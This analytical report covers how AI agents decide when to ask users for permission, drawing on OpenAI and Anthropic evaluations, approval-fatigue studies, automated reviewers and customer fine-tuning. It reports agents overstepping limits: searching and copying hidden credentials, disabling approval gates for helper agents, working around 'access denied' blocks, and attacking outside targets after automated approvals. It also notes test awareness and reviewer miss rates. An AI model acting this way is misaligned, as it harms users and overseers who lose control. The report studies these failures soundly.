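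This reward teaches an agent to leave the edit alone, but not to ask about it. The agent can earn the reward without ever mentioning the conflict, even if the user would gladly have dropped the edit. Training made GPT-5.3-Codex less likely to destroy the edit, but OpenAI relied on instructions added to the command-line product to prompt the model to ask.

### When GPT-5.6 Sol did more than users wanted

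Progress in reducing destructive edits didn't prevent other kinds of overreach. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and more capable model, reportedly went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work. In one incident, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials on the user's computer, copied three files to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to find or move credentials.

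OpenAI also investigated cases in which agents had deleted users' files. Most reportedly involved agents with full access to the machine and no sandbox. This fits the idea that permissive customers depend most on the model's restraint, but it doesn't show that Sol behaved worse for them. Sandboxed agents may have made the same mistake but done less damage, so nobody had reason to report it. People who give an agent full access may also give it riskier work.

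OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misbehaviour in coding to a mix of the model being too eager to finish the task and assuming that it may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. In the formula, such a model sets p close to zero whenever it finds no explicit ban, so it doesn't ask. Lowering its threshold for asking would help little until it got better at recognising what the user hadn't authorised.

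OpenAI tested whether models respect barriers by putting them in simulated workplaces where something had just blocked them, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest level of reasoning effort, Sol instead looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI left out the safeguards that would have stopped many of these attempts in practice. It built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra's lower rate doesn't come from practice on the test.

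OpenAI ran a second comparison on more ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had Sol and Astra each produce the final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times.

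One of Astra's 34 cases directly involved approval gates. A user asked for a helper agent that would check code every hour, fix failing tests and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. An agent that sets up other agents can therefore remove their approval gates as well as ignore its own.

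At these rates, approving every task is also a poor use of time. With one flag per 1,595 tasks, a one-minute approval before each task adds up to about 27 hours of work per flagged action, so it is worthwhile only if a flagged action would do more harm than losing that much work. For Sol the figure is about 12 hours. A company gains much more if the agent, or a filter around it, can pick out the few actions a person should review.

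The simulation is limited to one turn of each conversation and to OpenAI's own employees, whose habits and permissions may differ from those of a bank's employees. Astra's written reasoning referred to a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so test awareness may partly explain Astra's better behaviour. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning referred to a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour in the incident with the remote job.

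### How much a wrapper adds to a better-trained model

OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, written instructions about when it must get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. Because the list of actions is in the wrapper rather than the weights, OpenAI can give different products different policies without training a new model.

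OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with email, browsers, project management and sales software. The tasks had vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks, first without the policy and then with it.

A separate test used an automatic reviewer. Tenten, a site for software developers, gives results for both models with and without the reviewer. Its figures without the reviewer match OpenAI's statement to business customers that Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol. Its figures with the reviewer are second-hand.

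| Added safeguard | Sol without it | Sol with it | Astra without it | Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation policy | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Automatic reviewer | 22.0% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The better model and the added safeguard are substitutes, because each prevents fewer unintended outcomes when the other is in place. The reviewer prevents 17.7 unintended outcomes per 100 tasks for Sol but only 0.6 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra prevents 19.6 per 100 tasks without the reviewer and 2.5 with it. The confirmation policy similarly prevents 10.8 per 100 tasks for Sol and 0.4 for Astra.

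The reviewer removes 80% of Sol's unintended outcomes but a quarter of Astra's, so Astra's remaining mistakes seem to be harder to catch as well as fewer. They may be cases where it is unclear what the user has permitted. When OpenAI tested a reviewer on actions that it had edited to make them unauthorised, the reviewer did somewhat worse in such cases.

The confirmation policy works best on actions it names. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, while unauthorised messages fell only from 12.9% to 8.4%. Astra leaked data at almost the same rate with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). An agent can ask before making a purchase, but it may leak data without noticing, in which case it can't ask first.

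Training for confirmations explains only part of the gap between the two models. OpenAI changed Astra's training throughout, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, which penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. It also ran a version of the computer-use test during training, which could have influenced the company's decisions. The tests count only bad outcomes, so they don't show whether Astra interrupted users more often than Sol did.

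Trained restraint adds little on these tests for a company that already uses a reviewer, so that company has less reason to ask for it. A company without a reviewer gains almost eight times as much. But Astra alone also did better than Sol with a reviewer (2.4% against 4.3%), so a company that was satisfied with Sol behind a reviewer might decide that Astra can run without one. Training an agent to be careful could therefore lead customers to loosen their restrictions and give it longer jobs.

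The evidence from Anthropic is less direct. Anthropic also trains Claude to pause when a situation is ambiguous, and Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which the formula predicts because a complex task gives the agent more chances to be wrong. But auto mode discourages those questions, so how often Claude asks depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Claude Fable 5.1 came between Astra and Sol in OpenAI's computer-use test, but OpenAI designed the test and used it while training its own model, so the test probably favours that model.

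### Asking during long jobs

A model trained to ask for permission can still act without getting it, whereas an approval gate would block the action. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed this in Astra. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra often attacked software projects outside the exercise, and in 81% of cases it tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions. In 27%, it proceeded after receiving only automated messages, which it sometimes recognised as automated in its reasoning.

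Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A company can therefore get much of the benefit by writing its limits down. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was simulated affected its behaviour.

OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are an example of a developer adapting one model to longer work. A dot is an always-on agent that runs on Astra, has its own cloud computer, and follows up on tasks through email, text messages and Slack. OpenAI gave dots their own confirmation policy to suit this work. Outside and internal testers then found that dots sometimes handled sensitive disclosures badly or failed to ask when they should have. Changing the written policy was enough to fix these problems in the situations OpenAI retested, including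 some where the user had told the dot never to ask.

Longer work also makes it harder to know what the user has authorised. In one test, OpenAI changed the task or the dot's permissions partway through, for example by revoking access. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 where the permissions changed explicitly. In another test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks, and the limits often changed between tasks without anyone saying so. Dots moderately exceeded their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe. A dot might carry information from one task into an unrelated one or edit a shared document.

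More time alone didn't have this effect. In the test with blocked actions, Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 17.2% of runs when it had a simulated budget of four minutes, and in 15.4% when it had four hours. The difficulty seems to come from accumulating tasks and permissions, which a company would ask of an agent that works all week. Training a model for such work therefore involves teaching it to track whose permission covers what, even if it can already do each task.

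### Why OpenAI made these changes

OpenAI gives a reason for each of these changes, though a published reason may leave out commercial ones.

| Change | Where OpenAI made it | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations in Operator | The model, with watch mode in the product | Its own risk policy and mistakes in internal tests |
| Confirmations in ChatGPT agent | The weights, with watch mode in the product | Limiting the likelihood and impact of mistakes |
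| Rewards for preserving users' edits in Codex | The weights, later also instructions | Destructive behaviour it had observed |
| Astra's stronger respect for restrictions | The weights | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face incident |
| Revised confirmation policy for dots | The wrapper | Failures found by testers |

Operator is the clearest case of a policy that customers' restrictions didn't prompt. OpenAI wrote the policy with its legal, security and policy teams and had testers in 20 countries look for weaknesses before the first release, when no company had yet had the chance to restrict the product. OpenAI may still have expected that few people would let an agent spend their money without asking, and a policy written to meet that expected demand is hard to distinguish from one written for safety.

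The reasons for Astra's training are more mixed. OpenAI lists training the model to respect safety restrictions among the safeguards it strengthened after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests it was responding to an observed failure. But when it presented the results to businesses, it argued that companies need confidence in how a model will act before they give it access to their systems. Its test used situations those companies fear, such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. OpenAI used the test during training, so customers' worries could have influenced the weights. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether any customer asked for the test, and it had reason to fear the same mistakes internally.

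## Approval fatigue and the pressure to loosen permission prompts

A permission prompt protects the user only if she thinks before she answers. Figures Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that Claude Code users often don't. They approved 97% of its permission prompts, and a growing number had changed their settings to see fewer. If customers loosen restrictions like this as they use agents, their current restrictions are a poor guide to how much autonomy they will allow by the time a developer finishes its next model.

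### How users respond to permission prompts

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Most commands that Claude proposes are probably routine, so someone who read every prompt might still approve nearly all of them. Users can also ask Claude to research a task and propose a plan before it changes anything, and they rejected 39% of those plans, so they evidently do object when a decision seems worth their time. The comparison is imperfect, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a single command gives them much less to disagree with.

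In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between the two figures. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Many users approve commands in advance. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is almost as broad as allowing any command, since a program can delete files or upload data just as easily. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses all prompts.

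These users still had an approval step but had removed much of its effect, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that automatic approval rises with experience. The figures are less informative about a bank whose administrator forbids the bypass mode and ignores programmers' own rules, because its programmers can't remove the prompts, though they can still stop reading them.

### The test with a planted command

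Anthropic measured how well people review permission prompts in a coding study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, but it never ran.

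The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, which would help to separate the two explanations.

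With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubts are that Anthropic sells the product that did well in the study, and that the test may not represent ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than programmers protecting their own work, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them pay more. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the study whether people are more careful after making a mistake.

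Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allow training on their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

But users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's Claude website about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious damage, even if people review them well. The real sessions therefore support the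 claim that automated review is safer less strongly than the experiment does.

### What happens when the reviewer misses most mistakes

The earlier rule for when an agent should ask assumed that the user notices every mistake. If she notices only a share d of them, asking is worthwhile when

dpC > c.

As before, p is the chance of a mistake, C is its cost in minutes, and c is the time the question takes. Dividing both sides by dC gives the chance of a mistake above which asking saves time:

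p > c / (dC).

The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's study to the earlier example of the deleted folder, with a 2% chance of a mistake, a loss of 500 minutes if it happens, and a question that takes one minute.

| Share of mistakes the user catches | Average loss that asking prevents | Asking saves time if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.7 minutes | 1.2% |
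| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.36 minutes | 1.5% |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 0.5 minutes | 4% |

In this example, asking the user for permission saves more time than it takes only if the user catches more than 10% of mistakes. At the testers' average catch rate, it saves slightly more time than it takes, but after 50 prompts it takes twice as much time as it saves.

The calculation somewhat overstates the time permission prompts take, because a person who barely reads a prompt probably doesn't spend a minute on it. If she clicks "approve" after three seconds, she spends 0.05 minutes, and even a 5% catch rate saves ten times as much. But this holds only if she is at her desk when the agent asks. If it asks at midnight and she approves without reading at eight, the company bears the whole delay. The earlier example valued that delay at 15 minutes of her time, while her approval prevents an average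 loss of only half a minute. Inattention therefore weakens the case for prompts most on long, unattended jobs.

Most prompts also concern actions much safer than deleting a folder. If a command has a one in 10,000 chance of causing the same loss, a user who catches 5% of mistakes prevents an average loss of 0.15 seconds per prompt, less than the time it takes to click. These prompts may also make her less likely to notice a dangerous one. A developer that has trained its model to ask only about consequential actions would therefore lose some of the benefit of that training if the product added fifty routine prompts for each question the model asked.

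### How automated review works

Auto mode removes most routine prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit project files without review, because the user can inspect the edits afterwards. It also follows the user's rules, except those that would allow almost any command. The remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model.

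That model first makes a quick decision that favors blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again with longer reasoning. It sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a dangerous action.

A blocked action doesn't normally stop the job. Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running in an automated script, where nobody can answer prompts, Claude Code ends the run instead.

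In March, Anthropic tested this arrangement on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the second look reduced this to 0.4%. At that rate, a job with 500 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about twice, and each block would usually require one more attempt. With manual approval, the same job might stop dozens of times.

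The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model and had outsiders attack the system to find weaknesses, so the March figures may be out of date.

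Whether automated review makes a company less safe depends on how well its people were reviewing before. If Claude attempts ten dangerous actions in a year, a careful reviewer who catches 95% lets through an average of 0.5, the automated reviewer lets through 1.7 at its March rate, and people as inattentive as the testers let through 8.6. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, it based its argument on the typical user, who doesn't check every action carefully.

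### How the default changed

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026. In early June, it let customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud turn the feature on (Anthropic, 2026), and on 10 July it made auto mode generally available. Auto mode became the default for individuals and small teams on 14 August, but Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change.

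That difference soon ended. Version 2.1.283 extended the default for interactive sessions to every plan and cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic had released a later version by 3 October, according to its changelog. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on individual and small-team plans.

Limits still apply in some cases, including organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA settings and runs that a script starts without a person at the keyboard. From version 2.1.302, scripted runs begin in manual mode unless the customer chooses otherwise, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has already arranged that approval. A company that wants completely unattended agents therefore still has to choose this itself.

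Anthropic's changes also went further than some users wanted. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, objected to a 1 July release that let the agent continue on its own if it asked for direction and got no answer within about 60 seconds, calling the change a "misfeature". A timer like this keeps the agent from waiting all night, but it also removes the protection when the user is away, because the question then only delays the job by a minute.

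### How Codex gained network access

OpenAI loosened a different kind of restriction after users asked for network access in the cloud version of Codex, which had launched without it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that needs to install a package the user forgot to include when setting up the project. Without network access, the agent may be unable to finish, however capable it is. If it discovers the missing package three hours into a job, most of that work may be wasted.

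Customers could then allow the agent to reach only certain sites or the whole internet. OpenAI warned them about hostile instructions on websites, leaked passwords and code with restrictive licences. Network access stayed off by default, so cautious companies didn't have to do anything to stay protected. After Anthropic's change to Claude Code, by contrast, companies that prefer manual approval have to ask for it.

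OpenAI had presented the offline launch as a cautious first step while it gathered feedback, so it may have expected to relax the limit anyway. Feedback of this kind also overrepresents people who want fewer restrictions, so OpenAI could have heard mainly from them even if most customers were content. A programmer whose job fails because a package is missing is more likely to write in than a bank that is happy with an offline agent.

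### When permission for one chore becomes a general rule

Users can also loosen an agent's limits by accident. Many agents now keep notes about a user's preferences and read them in later sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a note records that the user didn't want to confirm something trivial.

They gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the simulated user objected, for example by saying it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a much more serious task, such as a payment run. Every serious task contained a problem that should have made the agent stop, and the agent would find it if it looked. A model that rated the stakes from 1 to 10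 gave the chores a median of 2 and the serious tasks a median of 9.

Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account nobody had verified. The notes came only from coding chores, but they weakened the models' caution about as much in everyday matters as in coding.

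Part of the problem was how the agents wrote their notes. One of Sonnet 4.6's notes recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", although the user had been talking about one chore. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Better notes wouldn't solve the whole problem, because agents that received the full transcript of the chore instead, and could see how trivial it was, still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

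The notes also stopped agents from running checks that didn't involve the user. She had asked for fewer interruptions, and a silent check of an account number wouldn't have interrupted her. An agent can reasonably work overnight without asking only because it runs such checks, so a remark meant to save a few seconds can remove a long job's main protection.

These percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in real use. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose it, used mostly Claude models and fairly short tasks, and loaded the note every time. A real agent might have many other notes, including some that tell it to be careful. Still, the effect is so large that a much weaker version would matter to a company whose agents remember thousands of conversations.

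The experiment did not change the models' weights. The notes are part of the wrapper, and deleting them would restore the agent's earlier behaviour. A developer could also train against the problem by rewarding agents that apply a permission only where the user gave it, which Liang and colleagues suggest as future work. Users' impatience with prompts would then give the developer a reason to train for more restraint.

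### Why fewer prompts make long-horizon training more valuable

Before Anthropic released auto mode, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, had started to build his own version. Vorwerck reports that his program used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Nuro's engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. After switching to Anthropic's version, Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for him to review.

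With manual approval, that job would have stopped at the first prompt after he left. A model that can work for seven hours would have done no more overnight than one that can work for 30 minutes, so Nuro would have had little reason to pay more for the seven-hour model. Without the prompts, it has a reason to. If enough customers respond the same way, training models for longer tasks becomes profitable, as it did in the earlier example when a sandbox led fifteen companies to allow longer runs.

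Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Anthropic says auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers submit about 25% more code changes. The second figure probably overstates the benefit, because Anthropic chose which customers to feature and the most productive programmers may have adopted auto mode first. Anthropic connects auto mode to training fairly explicitly, presenting it as a way to make models built for long-running work, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical to leave alone for hours.

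Permission prompts were meant to keep people in control, but they were so tiresome that users bypassed them and developers replaced them. The replacement lets customers run agents for longer, which makes a model capable of longer runs more valuable to the developer. This feedback weakens the idea that cautious customers hold back long-horizon training.

Customers are still cautious about some actions. Zhou checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Users can also read and approve a plan and switch to auto mode in one step, so they make their judgement at the start of the job, while they are still at their desks. Customers like these need a model that can work for hours and still stop before the few actions they want to check.

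It is harder to show that users' impatience with prompts caused any particular training. Opus 5 already existed when Anthropic announced the new default, and auto mode is also the default for Anthropic's own staff. The company may have trained models for long tasks for other reasons, then found that permission prompts kept people, including its own engineers, from using them that way. In that case, the training helped loosen the restrictions before looser restrictions could encourage more of it.

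## Fine-tuning by customers and custom models

A company that wants its agent to stop before certain actions can also train a custom model to do so. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets a version of the model that nobody else uses. This is the most direct way for a customer to train its own rules into a model's weights. But the rules normally stay in that version. OpenAI opened the method to its customers in 2025 and is closing the service.

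### What the customer supplies and what comes back

Suppose a retailer wants its agent to get a manager's approval for any refund above $500. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred example requests and allows up to 50,000. The retailer uploads its examples, sets some aside for validation, and writes a grader. OpenAI screens the examples and runs the reinforcement learning.

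OpenAI saves checkpoints during training and keeps the three with the best validation scores. It then tests the model for 13 kinds of harmful output, such as harassment and advice on committing crimes, and blocks it if it fails too often. If it passes, the retailer can use one of the checkpoints through the API like any other model. The tests don't cover unapproved refunds, so the retailer has to test its own rule.

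The method suits rules with a clear answer, such as "get approval above $500". Experts would disagree about how to apply a rule like "be careful with large refunds". The model must also succeed at least occasionally before training starts.

An agent needs to practise with tools, which OpenAI's original service didn't allow. *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk by Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, describes a later version called Agent RFT. During training, the model calls tools on the customer's own servers, and the customer can run the grader there too. Each call carries an ID that identifies the attempt it belongs to, so the retailer's grader can examine everything the agent did as well as its final reply. The grader could then penalise an unapproved refund that the agent never mentioned.

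The retailer would need a mock refund tool that moves no money. Hang says customers build mock tools when the real ones are unsafe in training. He finds them useful for teaching a model to call a tool correctly, but much less useful for teaching it to reason about what the tool returns.

### What the grader teaches a refund agent

Suppose the retailer's grader gives 1 point for a correct resolution and subtracts 2 points for any refund above $500 that no manager approved. When the agent asks for approval, a simulated manager answers in time 90% of the time, and the agent then resolves the request correctly. In the other 10%, the request stays unresolved and the agent scores 0. An agent that always asks for approval averages 0.9 points on refunds above $500.

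Another agent skips approval for a share s of these refunds. If the refunds are otherwise correct, each unapproved one earns 1 − 2 = −1 point, so the agent's average is

0.9(1 − s) + s(1 − 2) = 0.9 − 1.9s.

If the agent skips approval one time in ten, it averages 0.71 points, so training favours asking. With a penalty of only 0.05 points, an unapproved refund would earn 0.95 points, and training would favour skipping approval. If the grader catches every violation, asking scores better only when the penalty is above 0.1 points. A penalty of 2 points works as long as the grader catches more than 5% of violations.

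A penalty can also be too large. Suppose the retailer has a simpler agent that can't ask for approval and then continue. It can only resolve a request itself or escalate it, which means handing the whole request to a person and earning 0 points. When it handles ordinary requests itself, it resolves 80% correctly, but in 5% of cases it misreads the order and makes an unapproved refund above the limit. With a penalty of L points, it averages 0.8 − 0.05L points per request.

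| Penalty | Large refunds, always asks | Large refunds, skips approval one time in ten | Ordinary requests, resolves them itself | Ordinary requests, escalates all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 points | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 20 points | 0.90 | −1.09 | −0.20 | 0 |

Once the penalty exceeds 16 points, the simpler agent does best by escalating every request. If an unapproved refund really costs the retailer 20 times what a resolved request is worth, the agent is right to escalate everything and isn't ready for the job. But if the retailer set the penalty at 20 points only to be safe, it has paid to train an agent that forwards every request to its staff.

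More training with the same grader may not help, even if the retailer lowers the penalty. If every attempt at a request ends in escalation, all the scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The retailer could avoid this by giving partial credit for escalating requests that really need a person. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* similarly recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, and it warns against training data in which one answer dominates. If nearly all the retailer's examples required approval, the agent could score well by asking for approval every time.

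### What customers could buy in late 2026

In 2025 OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to large companies as the "tailored option", according to Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents. OpenAI has since begun phasing out new fine-tuning on its self-serve platform, according to its *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job there.

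Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended sooner. OpenAI's guide lists only o4-mini for it, and OpenAI planned to shut that model down on 23 October 2026. Zi and Hang also mention GPT-5 as a base for Agent RFT, and the original August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. In April, a month before OpenAI began restricting access, Microsoft (2026) made training for o4-mini available from more than 13 regions at lower prices. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that a job pauses automatically when it has cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest checkpoint or resume training with no further limit on the cost.

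Amazon lets customers intervene much earlier in a model's training. *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), an announcement by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a service that gives customers unfinished versions of Amazon's Nova models. Customers can mix their own data with Amazon's, add their own safety guardrails, and run reinforcement learning with a grader on their own systems. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* adds that customers can use their own software to coordinate multi-turn agent tasks or graders that take more than 15 minutes. The service costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025).

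Amazon also offers reinforcement fine-tuning without that subscription. In February 2026 it extended the method to models with public weights, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Qwen models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control over training. The customer provides the data, training code and rewards, and Tinker runs the computation (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026). *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training the small model Qwen3-8B from 17 July 2026. Training on 100 million tokens would cost $44, though Tinker charges separately for reading input and generating the agent's attempts.

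These services cost far more than changing an approval setting, once the work of writing tasks and a grader is included. A retailer that only wants to cap refunds at $500 can set that limit in the refund tool. Fine-tuning makes more sense when applying a rule requires judgement, such as recognising when several small refunds are really one large one.

### Whether customers add skill or restraint

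Zi and Hang report results from companies that used Agent RFT. Some are F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's choices that were right with the share of the right choices that it found.

| Company | What its agent does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Chooses which code files to edit | F1 score about 5 points higher with 100 examples and 10 points higher with 1,000 |
| Cosine | Writes code in companies' projects, using more than 30 tools | Outperformed leading models on several coding tests |
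| Mako | Writes fast code for graphics chips | Beat the previous best by about 72% when it chose the best of three attempts |
| Ambience | Matches diagnoses to one of 70,000 billing codes | F1 score 5 points higher, with responses 18% faster |
| Genspark | Researches and makes presentations | 88% improvement on the worst earlier cases |
| Rogo | Analyses financial information | 21% improvement in linking claims to evidence |

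OpenAI chose these examples to promote its service, and the talk doesn't give margins of error. Mako's result also combines the effect of training with the benefit of choosing among three attempts.

All six companies trained mainly for skill, speed or quality, and none reports that its agent asked for approval more often or took fewer forbidden actions. Rogo comes closest, because an agent that supports its claims with evidence also makes fewer things up. VentureBeat reports that another customer, SafetyKit, raised its F1 score for content moderation from 86% to 90%. That model got better at applying rules to other people's posts, which is different from obeying limits on its own actions.

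Customers used training to make agents take fewer steps. Cognition's agent originally took eight to ten turns and learned to finish in about four by using several tools at once. Some of Cosine's runs took more than 100 messages before training, but these largely disappeared afterwards. Zi says such runs damage trust because customers can't tell when the agent will stop. OpenAI can also end an attempt that uses too many tool calls and penalise the agent for it.

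A limit on tool calls resembles the limits on steps that Pan and colleagues found in production systems. But Zi and Hang present it as a way to make agents more efficient, and an agent that does the same work in fewer steps hasn't lost any autonomy. The limit could even discourage caution if requesting approval counts as a tool call, because an agent close to its limit would then score better by skipping the request.

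The closest public test of restraint is *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* by Jesson, who works with fine-tuning tools from the company TensorZero. He trained o4-mini on the simulated shop in τ-bench, which tests whether agents follow policies. His grader scored a response 0 if it changed the shop's database without the customer's explicit confirmation. After training, the model did worse at the shop's tasks.

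This result is weak evidence about whether restraint can be trained, because Jesson used only two training conversations. His grader covered many other rules, such as checking the customer's identity, and he doesn't report separately whether the agent asked for confirmation more often. Training on the two conversations cost $202, at $100 per hour of training plus grading. Jesson estimated that training on all 332 conversations would cost about $10,600, but OpenAI's screening rejected the full set.

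In an example from OpenAI's guide, a fictional company wants a model to answer questions about its security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review". Choosing the right label earns half the score, so the model is rewarded for answering "needs review" when the policy doesn't settle a question. A bank could use the same method to train an agent to hand over uncertain cases. OpenAI lists applying complex rules as one of three common uses, so some customers may already be doing this.

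On this evidence, customers fine-tune mainly to add skill. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes mostly from success stories that providers selected, and a bank has little reason to publish the rules it trained into its agent. Customers also have easier ways to add restraint. Hang recommends improving an agent's instructions and tools, and adding guardrails, before changing its weights.

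### Why the rules stay in the customer's copy

Providers can keep each customer's training physically separate from the shared model. Tinker uses a method called LoRA, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter to add to them. If W is a grid of weights in the original model, the customer's version uses

W + BA,

where B and A are two much narrower grids. For example, a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 weights between them, less than 1% as many. The provider can use the retailer's adapter for the retailer's requests and another company's adapter for the next request, with the same W for both.

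Contracts and account settings add to this separation. For example, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Info-Tech Research Group says a custom Nova model is private to the customer's AWS account, and notes that AWS's documentation doesn't mention a way to export the weights. The customer's rules therefore don't affect other companies, but the customer also can't easily move its model to another provider. Tinker's customers, by contrast, can download their checkpoints.

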